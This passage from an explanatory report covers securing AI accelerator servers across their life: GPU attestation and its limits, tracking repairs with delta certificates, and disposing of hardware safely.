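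NVIDIA says the service is optional and that customers install it themselves. It also says that the program can read a server's settings but not change them, and that its source code is public, so customers can check what it sends. However, NVIDIA owns the cloud service that evaluates the evidence, and outsiders cannot inspect it in the same way. Some companies may also not want a supplier to see how heavily they use their GPUs.

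An intruder who controls the server could falsify the temperature and error readings, because the program runs on that server. Attestation would be harder to falsify, although the intruder could forward a report from another genuine GPU. Operators should therefore check that each GPU's identity matches the one they recorded on arrival, as well as that it passes attestation. Even then, with a daily check, a change could go unnoticed for nearly 24 hours.

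Maintenance will cause many harmless mismatches. At the rate Meta recorded while training Llama 3, 10,000 GPUs would have nearly five interruptions a day. Only some of these would lead to a replacement, but if staff do not update the records after each replacement, they will soon see so many false alarms that they start to ignore them.

### Repairs

Thummala and colleagues consider repair and refurbishment among the most likely stages for firmware tampering. Before sending a server away, the owner should remove its storage drives and revoke any passwords or keys stored on it.

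A unit returned from repair should go through the same acceptance tests as a new one. If its GPU identity differs from the recorded one, the repairer has supplied a different chip. That may be normal, because many makers send a replacement instead of repairing the original, but the buyer should get the new serial number from the maker and not only from the box.

The platform certificate also needs updating, or the server will fail every later comparison. A delta certificate lists the changes and refers to the original, so a server can accumulate a chain of signed changes over its life. For the servers in NIST's project, Dell's technicians used special tools to produce a new list, which Dell signed. Owners of Intel-enrolled machines uploaded the new configuration to Intel's website.

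A signature on a delta certificate proves who approved the change but doesn't prove that the new part is good. A dishonest technician could fit a counterfeit part and record it correctly. The owner can make this harder by having one person replace the part and another test the server before anyone signs the new record.

### Disposal

When a company retires a server, it has to erase the data on it and make sure nobody can use the machine's old identity to get back into the company's network. An accelerator's main memory loses its contents soon after the power goes off, but storage drives keep model weights for years. Dell offers drives that always encrypt their contents, so deleting the key makes the data unreadable within seconds. The server's owner should delete the key before the drives leave the building, and destroy any drive that fails to confirm the deletion.

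Staff should also clear the BMC's accounts and settings, revoke the certificates that the company issued to the server, and mark the server's serial numbers as retired. If they don't revoke the certificates, whoever buys the server may be able to present it to the company's network as a trusted machine.

An old accelerator that still works may be worth thousands of dollars, so selling it is better than destroying it to keep it from counterfeiters. The seller should include the serial number, purchase date, repair history and a recent attestation result, which would help the buyer check the unit. A dead accelerator still has the genuine board, cooler and labels that a counterfeiter needs, so its owner should return it to the maker, or remove the labels and have a recycler shred the rest.
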